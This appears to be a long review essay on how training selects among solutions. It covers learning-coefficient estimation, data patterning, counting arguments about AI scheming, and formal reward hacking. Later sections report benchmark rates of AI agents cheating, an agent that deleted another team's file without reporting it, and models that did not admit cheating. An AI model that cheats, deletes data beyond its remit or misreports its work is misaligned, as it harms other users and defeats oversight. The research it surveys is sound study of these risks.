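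The agent learned in three stages. At first it moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Then it took a fixed route to the top-left region, passing through the cheese when possible. Finally it went straight to the cheese. At each change of stage, the regret dropped sharply and the estimated coefficient rose sharply. But during the last stage the coefficient drifted down while the behaviour stayed the same.

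Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe similar evidence from supervised learning. In a 2025 experiment by Carroll and others, small transformers first approached a simple, general solution to a regression task and later moved to a more complex one that relied on memorising the training tasks. Levine notes that Khan and Rue derived stochastic gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule, which adds some mathematical support.

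These experiments show that training can resemble the theory, but nobody has derived how training steps convert to examples. Elliott and colleagues write that the relationship between their Bayesian formula and the endpoints of gradient descent is "yet to be formally characterized". They also ignore the formula's smaller terms, and note that a different starting distribution can delay or remove a transition.

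Cullen and colleagues study grokking, the late switch from memorising to generalising. The dataset stays the same during this switch, and they do not treat training time as a substitute for the amount of data. In their account, the network moves from a memorising solution with a high coefficient to a general one with a low coefficient, whereas the cheese-seeking agent moves in the opposite direction. They use the theory to determine which solution is statistically preferable, and the optimiser's dynamics to explain whether and when the network moves to it.

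This disagreement matters to an engineer who suspects that a network has settled on a simplified solution. If $n$ in the formula is the size of the dataset, the engineer needs more data. If $n$ grows with training time, training for longer on the same data might be enough.

Levine proposes working this out first for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between their layers. Theorists can solve their training exactly for suitable starting weights. The network learns the patterns that link inputs to outputs one at a time. With two matrices, the learned strength $a$ of a pattern whose true strength is $s$ follows

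$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt} = 2a(s-a),$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. From a small starting value, $a$ barely changes for a long time, then rises quickly to $s$ and stays there. Stronger patterns rise earlier, so the loss falls like a staircase.

Levine's open problem "Opposing staircases" is to prove or refute that a suitable measure of complexity rises as the loss falls. Finding the measure is part of the difficulty. Each flat stretch of the loss lies near a saddle, a point from which some directions lead downhill. The local learning coefficient makes sense only at a local minimum, because near a saddle the volume of settings that do at least as well does not shrink to zero. Levine suggests counting only settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the saddle's, above or below. A full proof would cover only linear networks.

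### Estimating the coefficient

For a network of any size, researchers estimate $\lambda$ by sampling. They start from the trained weights and run gradient descent with random noise added at each step, together with a pull back towards the starting point. This produces a cloud of nearby settings in which low losses are more common. The estimate compares the average loss in the cloud with the loss at the trained weights:

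$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average } \hat L(w) - \hat L(w^*)\big).$$

The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the sampling is weighted towards low losses, and a common choice is $1/\ln n$. In a bowl-shaped loss, each direction raises the average by $1/(2n\beta)$, so $d$ directions give the correct estimate of $d/2$, and any free directions add nothing to it.

The method is less dependable in large models. Ji and colleagues found that in Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, the usual sampler moves weights by several times their typical size and changes the model's predictions, so it no longer measures the neighbourhood of the trained network. A pull toward the trained weights can prevent this, but a pull that strong almost entirely determines the result.

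They therefore confined their samples to a region where the predictions stay nearly the same, and measured each attention head and feed-forward block separately. The resulting estimate was almost entirely a count of directions in which the loss curves upward more steeply than some threshold. The count did not level off as the threshold fell. It rose roughly fifteenfold when the threshold was lowered by a factor of 100, because the model has no clear gap between steep and flat directions. An estimate for a model of this size is therefore hard to read as a definite $\lambda$, let alone one accurate enough to detect a difference of 50.

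The estimates can still be useful for comparing parts of a network. Ji and colleagues removed each part of Pythia-1B and measured how much the predictions changed. On artificial strings of brackets, ranking the parts by this change roughly matched ranking them by estimated coefficient (a rank correlation of 0.64). On brackets in natural text, the correlation was only 0.16.

### Choosing data to change which solution wins

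The coefficient depends on the data, so one might choose training data that raise the complexity of an unwanted solution. Wang and Murfet call this approach patterning.

The first step is to measure how a property of the network would respond if one training example counted for more. Let $\phi$ be the property, such as the loss on some test, $\ell_z$ the loss on example $z$ and $L$ the average loss. The susceptibility of $\phi$ to $z$ is

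$$\chi_z = -\operatorname{Cov}(\phi,\ \ell_z - L),$$

where the covariance is over settings sampled near the trained weights. Some of these settings do unusually well on $z$. Giving $z$ more weight makes them more probable, so if $\phi$ tends to be high in them, its average goes up. One cloud of samples is therefore enough to predict the effect of changing the weight of any example, without retraining.

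Collecting the susceptibilities in a table $\chi$, with a row for each property and a column for each example, gives a prediction for any small reweighting $dh$. Patterning runs this prediction backwards:

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh \quad\Longrightarrow\quad dh = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu.$$

Here $d\mu$ is the desired change in the properties, and $\chi^{\dagger}$, the pseudoinverse of $\chi$, gives the smallest reweighting that would produce it. The engineer then trains a new network on the reweighted data. The equations hold only for very small changes, but real interventions are often large.

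Wang and Murfet tried this on the bracket task, in which some networks learn to count brackets (Equal-Count) and others learn to check that they nest properly (Nested). They measured susceptibilities for 30 of Li and colleagues' trained networks on 1,024 training strings, and looked for strings that affected the two kinds of network differently. Two types stood out. "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and their running count mostly has more closing than opening brackets.

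Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding more of them gives the network no evidence about which rule is right. According to the susceptibilities, though, extra almost-nested strings should raise the coefficient of Nested, and extra almost-equal strings should raise the coefficient of Equal-Count. Wang and Murfet trained 100 new networks on each version of the data and tested them on strings where the rules disagree. A network scores 100% on this test if it follows Nested and 0% if it follows Equal-Count.

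| Training data | Average score on disputed strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| More almost-nested strings | 0.4% |
| More almost-equal strings | 49.7% |

With more almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The other two rows do not directly give shares of networks, because a single network can score anywhere from 0% to 100%. Extra almost-equal strings increased the number of networks that learned Nested, but training still did not produce that solution reliably. Wang and Murfet suggest that almost-nested strings had a larger effect because they are rarer in the original data.

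Part of the prediction also failed, because almost-equal strings should have made Equal-Count more complex, but the measured coefficients fell for both kinds of network, and fell further for Nested. The intended outcome still occurred, though not through the intended mechanism. Wang and Murfet think the change to the data may have been too large for the linear approximation to hold.

The experiment needed networks that had learned each solution and a way to tell them apart. An engineer who has strings on which the two solutions give different answers could instead label those strings correctly and add them to the training data. Patterning would be most useful when people can recognise an unwanted solution but cannot produce enough examples to rule it out.

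Wang and Murfet's other main experiment used a language model with 3 million parameters. Such models develop an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will follow again. Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find the tokens most closely linked to this circuit and changed their weight in the loss, training four models at each weight. With a weight of zero, the circuit hardly formed. With double or quadruple weight, it formed earlier, and models with quadruple weight often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. All the changes raised the loss on ordinary text, and a weight of zero raised it most. The susceptibilities took about 500 times as much compute as training the model, although Wang and Murfet expect the ratio to improve for larger models.

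### Patterning in a larger model

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) later tested the method more realistically in *Patterning in Practice*, using a reward model with 9 billion parameters, 3,000 times as many as the earlier model. Reward models score answers so that developers can train chatbots to give better ones, and many of them favour long, heavily formatted answers. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this by pairing right and wrong answers in different styles. In its easy pairs the longer or more formatted answer is right, and in its hard pairs it is wrong.

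To raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on hard ones, the researchers calculated a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs and retrained the model. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Test | Original weights | After patterning |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy pairs | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench, same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
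| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The original model chose the wrong answer in most hard pairs, and the new one usually chose the right answer. But accuracy fell on easy pairs by about as much as it rose on hard ones, so the new model relied less on style without becoming more accurate overall. Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 29.9% to 65.9% for ordinary chat, but only from 29.1% to 29.4% for code.

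A serious side effect was that accuracy on easy pairs fell from 96.3% to 52.2% for requests that a chatbot should answer instead of refusing. Wang and colleagues traced most of the damage on these requests to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this in a further experiment. A more detailed target, with separate goals for each subject, raised overall accuracy on RM-Bench by 1.7 percentage points but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points.

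The theory did not determine how large the intervention should be, so the researchers tried a range of targets and strengths and chose ones that worked well. About 5% of the pairs received a negative weight, and for these the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers. The same weights also reduced the bias in models of the same family with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly in a model from another family.

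This study shares two authors with the original patterning paper, so it is not an independent replication. It also concerns a known bias that already had a benchmark. In larger models, the measurements may become less informative. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens by their susceptibilities and found 510 groups in a model with 14 million parameters, but only 241 to 358 in larger ones. Sampling is harder in more dimensions, which may explain part of the drop. The small model's groups did persist in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

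Patterning is also subject to the gap between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that a susceptibility is an average over sampled settings near the current weights and does not measure what the network does when training continues. The only way to find out whether a reweighting has the predicted effect is to train on the new data and test the result.

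## Does the number of bad solutions make a bad outcome likely?

Reweighting the data to suppress an unwanted solution works only if someone has identified that solution. A more general worry about training depends only on how many unwanted solutions there are. It is known as the counting argument:

1. Many different goals would lead a capable network to perform well in training.
2. Few of those goals are the one people intended.
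3. So training will probably produce a network with an unintended goal.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that training does not favour the intended goal strongly enough to make up for its rarity. Most of the dispute is about this premise, which often goes unstated.

### The strict and hazy versions

The best-known version concerns scheming, in which a network performs well in training to gain power later. In the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines rewarding a network for collecting gold coins during an episode (one run of the task). A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as coins, something that nearly always accompanies coins, or the reward itself. A schemer's goal could be almost anything beyond the episode, because scoring well now would help with nearly all such goals. So there are more possible schemers than non-schemers,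 and other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument.

Carlsmith has reservations about the counting argument because it treats every individual network as equally likely. Most arrangements of car parts are not cars, but factories still build cars because they do not arrange parts at random. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every goal that is not schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 extra steps are enough to cancel that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. However, a training step can separate schemers from non-schemers only if they differ in reward or in something else that training favours, and a perfect schemer would earn the same reward as a non-schemer.

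Carlsmith finds a hazier version of the argument more persuasive. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a network to scheme and still earn high reward, so without a good account of why training would avoid them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. The number of ways matters because it makes the hypothesis worth considering. Carlsmith would not give the same weight to the possibility that a network behaves well in order to get its developers a pay rise, which is just one peculiar goal. But this argument doesn't yield a probability, and Carlsmith describes it as unprincipled and informal.

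### The same argument predicts overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay for the blog AI Optimists. They point out that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalise, which is false. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to be right on new examples, while one that only memorises its training data can give any output on other inputs. There are far more functions of the second kind, so by the counting argument, training should select one of those.

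Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 worked problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training data is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992} \approx 2.75\times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}.$$

A function drawn at random from these would get about one new problem in 20,000 right, but real networks trained on this task generalise. Poisoned networks like those described earlier compute the bad functions, so the difference can't be explained by networks being unable to represent them.

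This refutes any argument that gives equal weight to every function that fits the training data. Belrose and Pope think it also refutes the hazy version, because there are "lots of ways" to overfit too. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

That figure is much stronger than the comparison supports. A network overfits when it fails on new examples of the same kind as its training data, but a network with any of the goals in the counting argument would succeed on such examples. The CoinRun agent succeeded on them without learning to seek the coin, and nearly all of the bracket networks did so without learning to check nesting exactly. Success on familiar kinds of input is therefore weak evidence of which of these goals a network has learned.

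### What exactly to count

Giving every possibility equal weight also leads to contradictions. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random on the circumference, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. A "random chord" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to draw it, and the same is true of a "random goal".

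In the comments on the post, one reader objected that friendly goals would be a very small share of almost any space one might choose. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied that perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. The author accepts that counts are some evidence, but considers them weaker evidence the further they are from how training works.

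Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who has long argued that scheming is a serious risk, replied to Belrose and Pope that the arguments he favours were always about parameter settings, not functions. The difference can reverse the result. Suppose a program has 1,000 bits. A simple rule takes 100 of them and leaves 900 free, so $2^{900}$ programs compute it. A program that memorises takes 500 bits to store the training answers and 100 to determine what it does elsewhere, which leaves 400 free. There are then $2^{100}$ memorising functions and only one simple rule, but the memorising programs number

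$$2^{100}\times 2^{400} = 2^{500},$$

far fewer than the $2^{900}$ that compute the rule. Counted this way, the argument predicts generalisation, which is what happens.

This defends the method but does not establish the conclusion about scheming. Belrose answered that the correct calculation uses the distribution from which training draws its starting weights, and that such a calculation is no longer a counting argument. Another researcher, Alex Turner, asked how Hubinger could make such a count when Hubinger had said elsewhere that we know too little about parameter settings to do so. The claim that schemers take up more of parameter space than other networks is empirical, and nobody in the exchange offered a measurement to support it. The volume measurements described earlier compared ordinary image classifiers with deliberately bad ones, not networks with different goals.

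Carlsmith replied that counts can matter even when nobody knows the bias. If a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants and about 100 others, and all we know is that Bob ate out, we should take seriously the possibility that he ate Chinese food, even though he did not choose by lottery. That seems right, but Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* uses the same analogy to show how weak such evidence is. If Bob prefers Mexican food, he may eat Mexican even where Chinese restaurants outnumber Mexican ones ten to one. Any evidence about Bob's tastes can easily outweigh the count.

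### How weights change the answer

If $N_k$ is the number of solutions of kind $k$ and $\bar w_k$ is their average weight, meaning how readily training reaches each one, the probability of ending up with that kind is

$$P(k) = \frac{N_k\,\bar w_k}{\sum_j N_j\,\bar w_j}.$$

The table applies this to 1,000 invented solutions that all fit the training data. The weights in brackets are in the order of the rows.

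| Kind of solution | Number | Equal weights (1, 1, 1) | Intended goal favoured (1,000, 100, 1) | Harmless substitute favoured (1, 100, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 10 | 1% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Unintended but harmless | 90 | 9% | 45% | 91% |
| Harmful | 900 | 90% | 5% | 9% |

Every column has the same counts, but a different outcome is most likely in each. In the last column, the intended goal is even less likely than under equal weights, and a harmful goal is also less likely.

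A weight ratio of 1,000 is far smaller than those in Mingard and colleagues' experiments, and even in those experiments the weaker bias toward simple functions could not offset the number of complex ones. The likelihood of a bad outcome depends on both the number of bad solutions and the strength of the bias.

People disagree even about whether training's biases make scheming more or less likely. One argument that they make it more likely is that training favours simple solutions and a schemer can have a very simple goal. Carlsmith estimates that, in a network with $2^{50}$ concepts, choosing the simplest goal over a typical one saves at most about 50 parameters, because 50 bits are enough to point to any concept, at one parameter per bit. That is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

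Whether this is negligible depends on why simplicity helps. If a simpler goal helps only by freeing parameters for other uses that earn reward, 50 parameters hardly matter. If training favours simplicity for its own sake and each extra bit halves a solution's probability, a goal that is 50 bits simpler is about $10^{15}$ times as likely. In the log odds between solutions, a small difference in fit can outweigh that advantage, but only if the schemer fits worse. Schemers may also need extra machinery for deciding when to behave well, which could add more complexity than the simpler goal removes. Belrose and Pope add that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. None of these effects has a measured size.

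### Whether networks have goals to count

The counting argument also assumes that a network has a goal separate from the rest of the network. Belrose and Pope reject this, arguing that a network learns many habits triggered by different situations, and that a "goal" is a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. They think this makes goals easy to predict, because a network trained on behaviour that pursues some goal will pursue a similar one.

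The prediction is harder when two summaries fit the training behaviour equally well. In CoinRun, "go right" and "get the coin" described the same successful play, and an engineer can't work out which one will describe the agent once the coin moves just by treating goals as summaries. Carlsmith says the arguments in his report apply only to networks that do pursue goals, and he defends that assumption separately.

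### Unintended is not the same as harmful

Even a sound counting argument would show only that the goal is probably unintended, not that it will be harmful. Most of the evidence in earlier sections concerns a still weaker but well-supported claim, that fitting the data does not determine the goal.

A system can be called "misaligned" without being dangerous. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that some philosophers use the word for goals undesirable from a human point of view, and others for unintended behaviour that arises from a system's objectives. An agent that runs past a coin is misaligned in the second sense but poses little danger. In the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that many goals might be neither exactly what people intended nor deceptive, and that some of these could be safe enough in practice.

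The usual argument that unintended goals are dangerous is that power helps with almost any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in this: agents with most possible final goals would tend to seek power, at least if they choose effective means to their ends. But it adds that predicting a catastrophe requires two further significant premises. The claim about "most possible goals" also relies on counting, so it applies to trained networks only if training selects goals with roughly the probabilities that the count assumes.

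Harm does not require a power-seeking goal, either. A driving network that fails to brake for pedestrians in fog can kill someone without planning more than a few seconds ahead. In such cases, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' argument from simplicity is more relevant than the number of possible goals, because a network may learn a simple shortcut that does not work in fog. For deceptive goals, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that inductive biases determine which of the goals consistent with training will generalise, and rates the route to deception as "very unlikely to plausible".

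### Measuring which goals training produces

A few recent studies measure which goals or behaviours training favours. In the most direct, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young trained 108 agents by reinforcement learning to reach a coloured shape in a maze. An agent rewarded for reaching a red cross could learn to seek red things, crosses, or only red crosses. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

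Training didn't require the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects, but they largely did. A model that gave each object a single score per agent correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often for about 90% of the pairs left out of the fit. Describing the agents by their goals therefore works fairly well, though this doesn't show that they contain a separate goal.

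Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from a first stage of training often persisted after a second stage with a different target. Brown and Young model this by giving each feature a salience, which reflects how readily an agent learns to value it. If $\phi$ lists the features of the training target, $\phi'$ those of another object and $S$ the saliences, then for an agent that starts with no preferences and trains for long enough, the value $v$ of the other object is

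$$v(\phi') = v(\phi)\,\frac{\phi'\cdot SS^{\top}\phi}{\phi\cdot SS^{\top}\phi}.$$

Suppose an agent is trained to seek a red cross, and crosses are twice as salient to it as redness. The agent then values a blue cross at $4/5$ of the target's value and a red ring at $1/5$. "Seek crosses" and "seek red things" earn the same reward in training, and a count of possible goals includes each of them once, but the agent values the blue cross four times as much as the red ring.

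The model used 57 fitted parameters shared across an enlarged set of 298 agents, and it predicted their preferences from training history better than the alternatives tested. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. The evidence comes from one kind of network, one training algorithm and one random seed per agent, all in simple mazes.

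The training objective can also change how likely each solution is. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compared two objectives in grid worlds where a substitute goal usually earned the same reward as the intended one. Standard training maximises average reward over random environments, so a rare environment that separates the two goals has little effect. The resulting agents pursued the substitute. Other methods aim to minimise the worst expected shortfall from the best possible reward, which such an environment can determine. These methods were more robust, although they did not always find a policy that achieved this minimum.

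For language models, the solution that training finds appears to depend heavily on the starting model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that among the many ways to solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs favours those that change its predictions least. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers mainly reinforces responses the original model already found likely, including wrong ones on some problems. If these findings hold more generally, the vast number of goals far from the original model's behaviour matters little, but training may preserve or strengthen a bad tendency the model already has.

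A reward that is always correct can also teach the wrong behavior. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained a language model on multiple-choice questions with a correct reward that was confounded with the position of the answer. The model began selecting options that did not match its reasoning, although the training data contained no errors.

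Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied models that become broadly misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, on a narrow dataset. They varied the learning schedule in search of runs that fitted the data just as well but behaved better, and found no strong examples. Better-behaved solutions may still exist, but changing the schedule was not enough to reach them.

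The experiments with reinforcement learning are therefore evidence against giving every goal equal weight when predicting which one training will produce. They do not show how much weight to give scheming, because they test preferences for objects, substitute goals in small worlds and changes in a model's answers, rather than long-term plans to gain power.

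## How well people can specify the loss they want

Even if training always found the best solution to its loss, people would still have the hard task of choosing a loss and data that capture what they want. Two theoretical results show that almost any proxy can reward worse behaviour, and that watching people is not enough to work out what they want. A proposal from October 2026 is to test networks against many separate requirements instead of trying to find one complete loss, and it comes with a statistical guarantee.

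### When a higher score means worse behaviour

Reward hacking means scoring higher on a proxy while doing worse at what people wanted. In one case, an agent trained on a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. Researchers usually discuss this in terms of rewards, which are losses with the sign reversed.

The first formal definition comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, such as a trained network, and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward it earns on average. A true reward (1) and a proxy (2) are hackable if there are two policies for which

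$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If policy $\pi$ has a higher proxy reward than policy $\pi'$ but a lower true reward, switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ improves the proxy reward and makes the outcome worse. If no such pair exists, improving the proxy reward can never lower the true reward, however the network is trained.

Their example is a robot that earns a reward for each room it cleans. The rewards below are for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order.

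| True rewards | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone scores higher than the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: attic and bedroom score higher than the kitchen alone |

Roughly, a proxy can leave out details safely if all of them together matter no more than any single detail it includes.

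The two safe proxies are safe only because this robot either cleans a room or does not. If it could also choose at random, the proxy and true reward in the first row would be a hackable pair. A policy that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on both rewards. A policy that cleans the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time scores lower on the proxy (0.9) but higher on the true reward (1.9).

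Skalse and colleagues study environments with finitely many states and actions, where policies may choose actions at random. They prove that a proxy reward can be hacked, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, unless the two rewards rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof is short when policies can remember what they did earlier. If the pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. A mixture of these two policies flips a weighted coin at the start, then follows the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. Increasing $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 raises both rewards from their minimum to their maximum. Every policy therefore earns the same true reward as the mixture with $\lambda = \alpha$, for some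 $\alpha$, and the same proxy reward as the mixture with $\lambda = \beta$, for some $\beta$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the mixture halfway between them is better than the policy under one reward and worse under the other, which makes the pair hackable. So $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

Even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that rarely choose at random, every unhackable proxy is either constant or equivalent to the true reward. If we consider only a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone would want to use it.

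A reward for a narrow task, such as cleaning, is therefore nearly always hackable as a proxy for everything people care about. But the definition is very strict, since it is enough for the two rewards to rank one pair of policies, out of infinitely many, in opposite orders. It also counts harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change instead. That policy would score badly on dishes and well on human values, but nobody expects training to find it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition particularly strict, and gets an unhackable proxy by comparing only two policies. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and others in which optimising a deliberately imperfect proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings.

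### Behaviour does not reveal preferences

If people cannot write down what they want, a learning system might infer it from their behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows why this fails without further assumptions.

A driver who rolls through stop signs may care more about saving time than about the law, or may want to obey the law but be careless. Recordings of the driving look the same either way. The paper describes a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

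Any reward function at all is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. For the driver, three of the compatible explanations are:

- The driver wants nothing and just happens to drive this way.
- The driver wants to make exactly these movements and chooses them perfectly.
- The driver wants to avoid exactly these movements and is as bad as possible at avoiding them.

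More data cannot rule any of these out, since the argument already assumes that the observer knows the driver's policy perfectly. Whatever a system does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its shortfall at least half as large as the largest possible shortfall.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not resolve this ambiguity, although scientists usually handle such ambiguity that way and a similar preference helps neural networks generalise. Simplicity here means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Running an explanation's planner on its reward gives the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. The three absurd explanations are about as short as possible because they add only a few instructions to that description. A realistic explanation also has to encode a judgement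 about which actions were mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer. Reversing the signs of both an explanation's planner and its reward gives another explanation of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite.

Program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. The result is therefore only partly formal, and it applies to languages that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable.

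Inferring what people want from their behaviour requires normative assumptions, which are claims about people's wants or errors that observation cannot establish. For example, one might assume that a driver who regrets a manoeuvre made a mistake. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when others are being irrational. Asking people what they want requires such assumptions too, because answers are also behaviour, and someone has to assume that they are sincere and well considered.

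### How often current models exploit gaps

Experiments can test whether a system exploits a gap in its instructions. The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives AI agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which they cheat. It covers 20 models. The table combines the tracker's rates with rates from the same benchmark published in Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) and Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

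| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal describes one run in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The error ranges are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences in the table mean little.

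The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, even though every model faced the same scenarios. The presence of a gap in a task therefore doesn't determine how often a model exploits it, which supports the caution about the theorem. But a low rate in 25 scenarios doesn't show that a model's other tasks have no gaps, or that the model wouldn't exploit them.

How often agents cheat also depends on the conditions they work under. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, although they rarely did so when working alone. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that explicitly forbidding cheating on cybersecurity tasks reduced it but did not end it.

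Cheating also makes test results harder to trust. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations and warns that a model may seem to have an ability when it has only exploited the test. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, and the models often did not admit it afterwards.

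### Many requirements instead of one loss

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua base their framework, Aligned-PAC, on the observation that people find it much easier to list specific requirements than to write one loss that covers everything. Aligned-PAC extends PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of how well a learner does on new examples.

A requirement has three parts: a loss $\ell$, a distribution $\mathcal D$ of examples on which to compute it, and a threshold $\tau$ that the average loss must not exceed. The paper calls each of these triples a proxy. There is also a distribution $\mathcal T$ over requirements, which determines how likely each one is to come up. The aim is to find a network $h$ that minimises the probability of violating a randomly drawn requirement:

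$$\Pr_{(\ell,\mathcal D,\tau)\sim\mathcal T}\Big[\,\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\,[\ell(h,x)] > \tau\,\Big].$$

Networks A and B from the driving example show the difference this makes. The numbers are invented, and all losses range from 0 to 1.

| Requirement | Threshold | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate people on ordinary roads | 0.20 | 0.150 | 0.151 |
| Avoid collisions when the lane is blocked | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0 |
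| Stop fully at stop signs | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the three requirements are equally likely, A violates two-thirds of them and B one-third. This objective therefore ranks B first, although the average imitation loss ranked A first. A's better imitation doesn't improve its score, because both networks are already below that threshold. Hazards are also no longer a negligible share of the score, because people set the probability of the hazard requirement, regardless of how rarely hazards occur on the road. The last row shows a fault that a network would still have if it imitated perfectly.

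The theorem on hacking does not directly apply to this objective, because it relies on rewards that add up over actions, and a pass-or-fail threshold on an average does not. A network can still meet every requirement on the list and do harm that none of them covers.

### Testing a finished network on new requirements

A network that satisfies the requirements engineers trained it on may still fail others from the same population. To measure this, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua replace pass or fail with a squared violation, which is zero below the threshold and grows smoothly above it. If $r_t(h)$ is the network's average loss on requirement $t$, its risk under a distribution $\mathcal Q$ of requirements is

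$$R(h;\mathcal Q) = \mathbb E_{t\sim\mathcal Q}\,\big[\max(r_t(h)-\tau_t,\,0)^2\big].$$

In the table, A's risk is $(0 + 0.49^2 + 0.28^2)/3 \approx 0.106$ and B's is about 0.026. The mis-alignment gap is the difference between the risk over the whole population and the risk over the training requirements:

$$G(h) = R(h;\mathcal T) - R(h;\mathcal T_{\text{tr}}).$$

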